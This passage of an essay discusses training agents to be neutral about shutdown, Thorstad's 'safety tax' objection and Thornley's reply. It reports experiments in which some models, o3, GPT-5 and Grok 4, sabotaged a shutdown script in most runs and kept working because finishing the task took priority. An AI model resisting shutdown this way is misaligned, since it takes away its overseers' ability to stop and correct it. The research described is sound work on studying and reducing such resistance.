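With two lengths, this measure of randomness is highest when each has probability one half. A second measure was the share of the coins available in a given length that the agent collected. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both. These scores show that agents can learn to choose at random between lengths. They do not show whether the agents would refuse to give something up to delay shutdown, which is a further step in Thornley's argument.

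Thorstad objects that such agents give up too much. He compares their reasoning with a bad argument for not paying taxes. Whether or not you are going to be jailed, you would rather have kept the money, so you shouldn't pay. The mistake is to ignore the effect of paying on whether you are jailed. Similarly, a neutral agent does its best for each possible length of its life and ignores the value of making its life longer.

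In Thorstad's example, an episode lasts two steps, and the agent can press a button to add three more. An ordinary learner presses it and collects more coins, while the neutral agent presses it half the time. If the short episode offered 1 coin and the long one 100, the neutral agent would average 50.5 coins and the ordinary learner 100. Thorstad calls this loss a "safety tax" and notes that Cullen and colleagues know their measure of usefulness differs from the number of coins.

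Thornley answers a similar charge with an example from the philosopher James Joyce. A shady character offers to protect your car for $10. Whether you come back to an intact windscreen or a broken one, you would rather not have paid. You should still pay, because you prefer paying and having an intact windscreen to not paying and having a broken one. The POST-agent has no such preference between a long trajectory and a short one, so its reasoning is sound given its preferences, and it isn't making the tax-dodger's mistake. But the coins are still missing, and they matter to the people who own the agent.

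Whether the tax is justified depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without such training, and Thorstad thinks the evidence for dangerous resistance is weak. In an experiment he discusses, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models maths problems and warned them partway through that a script would shut them down. Three of the models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got round the script between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A stronger instruction, giving shutdown priority over everything else, reduced Grok 4's rate to 2%. Researchers at DeepMind then found that three leading models stopped resisting when the instructions also explained how to comply.

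Thorstad also argues that an agent that cares about human preferences would treat an urgent shutdown request as evidence that carrying on could be catastrophic. But Thornley designed his proposal for agents that developers have failed to align, such as one that wants only paperclips. The request is evidence about what people want, which that agent doesn't care about.

Such experiments can be hard to interpret, since a model may ignore a shutdown message only because it treats the message as possibly fake. *ShutdownMod* (2026), on which Thornley also worked, describes a way to reduce this ambiguity. It inserts a shutdown request into a recording of an agent at work and lets the agent check the request's signature before deciding whether to stop. The researchers also examined the agents' stated reasons for continuing, one of which was that finishing the task took priority.
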